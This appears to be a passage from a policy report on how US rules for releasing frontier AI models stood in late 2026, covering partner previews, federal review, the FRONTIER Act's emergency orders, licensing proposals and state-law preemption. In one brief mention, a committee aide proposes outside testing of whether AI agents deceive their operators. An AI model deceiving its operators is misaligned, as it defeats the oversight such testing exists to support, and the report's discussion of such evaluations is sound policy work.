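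Security is a good reason to choose few partners and to include large firms among them. Every new partner adds employees who might misuse the model and accounts that an attacker might steal. Ten makers of widely used software could also do more for public safety than a thousand businesses that each check their own website. When the maker of a popular web browser fixes a flaw, the fix protects everyone who uses the browser, including small businesses without access to the model.

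But this argument supports choosing partners by how many people depend on their software, not by their size. Two volunteers may maintain open-source code that thousands of companies use. The argument also doesn't justify giving partners a head start on new products, though that is hard to avoid in the security industry, where a company that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own code also learns how to improve the flaw-finding tool it sells.

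How long early partners keep their advantage depends on what the public eventually gets. The partners in the GPT-5.6 preview had a lead of 13 days, and many large companies would need that long just to approve a new tool. The lead from Mythos lasted longer for security work, because Fable 5's filters passed many such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A security start-up could buy Fable 5 in June and still lack the abilities its competitors had been using since April. Anthropic's programme for qualified security professionals did not begin until October. Even so, no public figures show that early partners have won customers from firms that had to wait.

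Altman wrote that a required preview for extra testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers". If developers choose instead, they may be competing with the businesses that need access. When OpenAI ended its contract with Cursor, it also withheld its next model, Astra. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, makes the rival Grok models. OpenAI said it distrusted SpaceX, and that may have been its real reason, but Cursor's users still had to go elsewhere for Astra.

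## Proposals for making release rules predictable

A developer with a finished frontier model needs to know whether the rules cover it, who decides on its release, when they must decide, and what happens if they refuse or don't respond. A homeowner who wants to build a garage can usually find much the same information about permits, including how to appeal, on the town's website.

As of December 2026, the federal review process handles these questions poorly. The threshold is classified, several offices take part, and officials have no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. Neither the June order nor the published accounts of the August framework explain what happens if officials object or do not respond.

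Clearer rules would not necessarily bring models to market sooner. Most of the delay in releasing new models in 2026 began with developers' own safety decisions, which a clearer federal rule would hardly have changed. A proposal can therefore make releases much more predictable while shortening delays by only a few days.

### Publishing the criteria for federal review

The proposal that would be easiest to adopt does not require a vote in Congress. The White House could publish the August framework, define "state of the art" and "national security risk", name one office for developers to contact and set a deadline for its replies. The government could tell developers what kinds of results would fail the test while keeping the test itself secret.

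This would answer the first two questions and part of the third. It might have shortened the wait for GPT-5.6. It might also have kept Fable 5 online if it had included a severity scale for bypasses, but it would not have helped with GPT-6 Astra.

However, officials can't publish criteria that nobody has written. OpenAI has proposed a blueprint for a federal framework, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that it lists obligations, such as evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, without stating what has to be in place first. Similarly, an agency needs a test that experts trust before it can publish a limit for hacking ability.

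Published criteria would also be easy to abandon, because the June order gives developers no rights they can enforce.

### A deadline after which silence means yes

Companies planning a large merger in the United States already follow a rule of this kind. They must notify the competition authorities and usually wait 30 days. If officials don't ask for more information by then, the companies can complete the deal, although the government can still sue later.

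For an AI developer, such a rule would answer the third question and half of the fourth. Officials could no longer hold a model back by doing nothing. But a small team of testers that can't finish in 30 days, and fears blame if something goes wrong, may object just before the deadline. In merger cases, a formal request for information extends the wait, often by months, so companies sometimes withdraw their notice and refile it to give officials another 30 days and perhaps avoid that request. An AI developer would have even more reason to accommodate officials if they could also send it an export-control letter. A deadline would work best if the law also limited extensions and required written reasons for an objection.

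A clear statutory waiting period can also delay releases more than vague, informal requests do. Suppose developers finish ten powerful models in a year. If officials informally ask for two of them to wait 60 days, the total delay is 120 days. If a statute makes all ten wait 30 days, the total is 300 days. If developers could submit each model 20 days before it was otherwise ready, the statute would add only ten days per model, or 100 days.

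The comparison therefore depends on how early officials will accept a model, and in August they asked for models as close to release as possible. Some businesses would still prefer the 300 days, because a company can schedule a product launch around a known 30-day wait but not around a one-in-five chance of losing two months.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft published on 4 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes provisions for published safety frameworks, reports before or at deployment, and licensed auditors. The draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years, ten times its current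 funding, and would have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a shorter version, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It sets no end date for the override, so accounts of a three-year override are now out of date. It also narrows the override to three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports.

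A developer could tell in advance whether the bill covers it. Basic duties apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heavier ones depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Revenue above | AI spending of at least | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $50 million | $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
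| Very large | $5 billion | $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it could not suddenly extend the rules to a developer that had planned to stay below the thresholds.

The other three questions hardly arise for an ordinary launch. The developer must publish a transparency report before or at deployment, as under state laws, but doesn't need an official's approval. A large developer must also have registered and paid a fee, or it risks a penalty of $10,000 a day.

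#### Emergency orders

The bill would, however, let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk of the catastrophic kind that the state laws describe. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
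2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
4. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. Renewing it requires new findings.

Every order must state what would get it lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. These provisions deal unusually well with what happens after officials say no.

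If the Secretary had used this procedure against Fable 5 on 12 June, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix and might have got the provisional order lifted early by meeting the stated conditions. But the order could have lasted until 27 July, whereas customers got the model back on 1 July under the improvised procedure actually used. Courts could have heard only constitutional challenges to the order before it became final.

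It is also uncertain whether Amazon's finding would have met the bill's threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's main evidence was that other AI models gave the same help, but those are also foundation models, so the company would have needed to rely on a different phrase, under which help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available".

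#### Closing the other routes

The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken for that reason. This would address the question of who decides, which caused much of the trouble in 2026.

Officials might still get around the new limits. A later Secretary could cite the risk of foreign military-intelligence use, as Lutnick did in June, and argue that they don't apply. The clause might cover an informal request like the one to OpenAI, but only a developer willing to sue would benefit.

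The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a largely favourable commentary, describes the clause as an attempt by Congress to take back some control from the executive branch. It also finds gaps. Only the verifiers assigned to roughly the five largest companies would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, and nobody would have to act on the referral. A new Under Secretary would run the system with no money set aside for it.

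The bill also doesn't require the department to publish methods for judging such risks, a gap that affects predictability more. Before making a finding, the Secretary must apply any methods the department has published, so a Secretary who publishes none has less to do before acting.

### Licences and compulsory audits

Under mandatory licensing, every covered model would need permission before release. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. But by June 2026, its chief executive was lobbying against required approvals.

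The best argument for licensing is that it would make official influence public. A statute could name the decision-maker, list the criteria and let a refused developer appeal. Without a deadline, though, licensing could be worse than the present arrangement, because an official who did nothing would keep a model off the market. Licensing would also delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and large developers could more easily afford the staff to deal with the licensing office.

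Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed something close to a licence on 7 October. NIST would write safety standards, and developers should not release covered models until an independent audit confirms that the models meet those standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

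Cantwell has published principles rather than a bill. A committee aide told Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that enforcement was still undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties. The aide suggested that national security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while outside firms might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. A developer could therefore need results from two sets of testers, and the article mentions no time limit for either.

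Auditors could make releases more predictable if developers knew their methods and had enough auditors to choose from. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a reason to report every weakness they can find. Such caution would have little effect on launch dates under the Act, because verifiers report at least every six months and can't block a release, but under Cantwell's plan it could hold up a model for weeks.

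A clean report also has little value to the developer under the FRONTIER Act. The Act protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits, but it doesn't prevent the Secretary from suspending a model that a verifier has just approved. Approval from the auditors that six companies promised to hire in their Joint Commitment wouldn't prevent a suspension either.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed a third approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

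| Proposal | Which models | Who decides | By when | If officials are silent or object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review in December 2026 | Classified threshold | NSA for coverage; several offices for review | Up to 30 days of access; no deadline for replies | Not stated publicly |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary launch | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The developer | Report due by launch | No approval needed |
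| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Same | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Order lapses; hearing and later court review |
| Cantwell framework | Those that could cause catastrophic harm | Independent auditor, using NIST standards | No limit reported | No release without a successful audit |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Most advanced models | Government; testers in dispute | Not reported | Court challenge to a block |

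Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban is predictable only if developers can tell what it covers, and the article argues that this one would cover systems already in use.

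### One national rule or a national minimum

People who want to override state laws mostly argue that the patchwork of these laws costs too much. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). Cruz also wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork".

State laws do impose a cost, but overriding them would have removed little or no known delay in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would also replace the state reports with a very similar federal report.

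The argument is stronger for future state laws. None of the three current state frontier laws requires certification or approval before a model is released, but any state legislature could add such a requirement. A developer that couldn't easily exclude that state's residents might then have to delay the launch everywhere. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing these requirements for the purpose of reducing catastrophic risk.

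Opponents think states are filling a gap that Congress left. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's override a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that it would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Trahan's office replied that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new rules.

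An override can itself be unclear. The June draft covered laws on developing models but not laws on using them, and the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where that line falls. If a state banned chatbots from recommending drug doses, it could say it was regulating use, but a developer could reply that complying would mean retraining the model. The FRONTIER Act's list of three subjects reduces this problem. But the Canary Institute warns that the override doesn't depend on the new federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states might still be unable to enforce their own.

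The alternative is a federal minimum that states can exceed, as they can with the minimum wage. Rules would be less uniform for developers, though the clauses in state laws that accept equivalent federal standards would remove some duplication. A compromise is also possible. In January, Republican Senator Todd Young said that a national standard might have to accommodate "narrow areas of state concern", such as deepfakes, and Cantwell largely agreed (Nextgov/FCW, *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard*, 2026).

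Giving only one government the power to hold a model back matters most for release dates. Congress could do this and still let states demand more detailed reports, impose larger fines or allow more lawsuits. Companies would pay more for lawyers, but they would not need a second government's approval to release a model.

### Discretion and the case for slower releases

The Trump administration has preferred to stay flexible. It can revise its framework in private, and Kessler, testifying for BIS, doubted that more regulation would bring more security. Risks change faster than rules, so a list of dangerous abilities written in early 2025 might well have missed what Mythos could do a year later.

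Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act agree that this is a problem but reject the remedy. An endorsement published by Capitol Releases argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and favours competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

Officials may need discretion to decide that a new ability is dangerous, but they don't need to leave developers unsure which office will contact them or how long an order will last. The emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act makes this distinction fairly well, since it lets the Secretary judge the danger but fixes most of the deadlines.

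Others consider slower releases a benefit. Amodei has called for slower AI development, and Sanders wants a pause. They may see the 300 days of waiting in the example above as the best argument for the statute, because security teams could use that time to fix software before attackers got a stronger model.

Vague rules are a poor way to slow releases. They slow the developers that officials happen to notice, who may not have the most dangerous models. They may also encourage developers to launch early, before anyone objects. People who want slower releases therefore also have good reason to support clear rules, though they would choose longer deadlines than the industry would.

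### Why Congress has not agreed

*Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that in September Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", but President Trump saw no role for Congress. Republican leaders would therefore have had to advance a bill their own president didn't want, weeks before an election.

Republicans would also have needed at least seven Democratic votes to pass a bill in the Senate, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness*, and Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations. Overriding state law divides both parties. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Trump officials still want an override, but Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican,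 called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The Senate negotiators also disagreed about who should test models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of "independent judges". Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

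Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, and Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce one requiring a "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either bill or on Sanders's ban.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. After Democratic gains in the November elections, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) expects the state patchwork to survive but thinks a federal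 standard could follow. Unless Congress or the White House acts unusually fast, developers who launch models in early 2027 will do so under the June order, an unpublished framework and three state laws.
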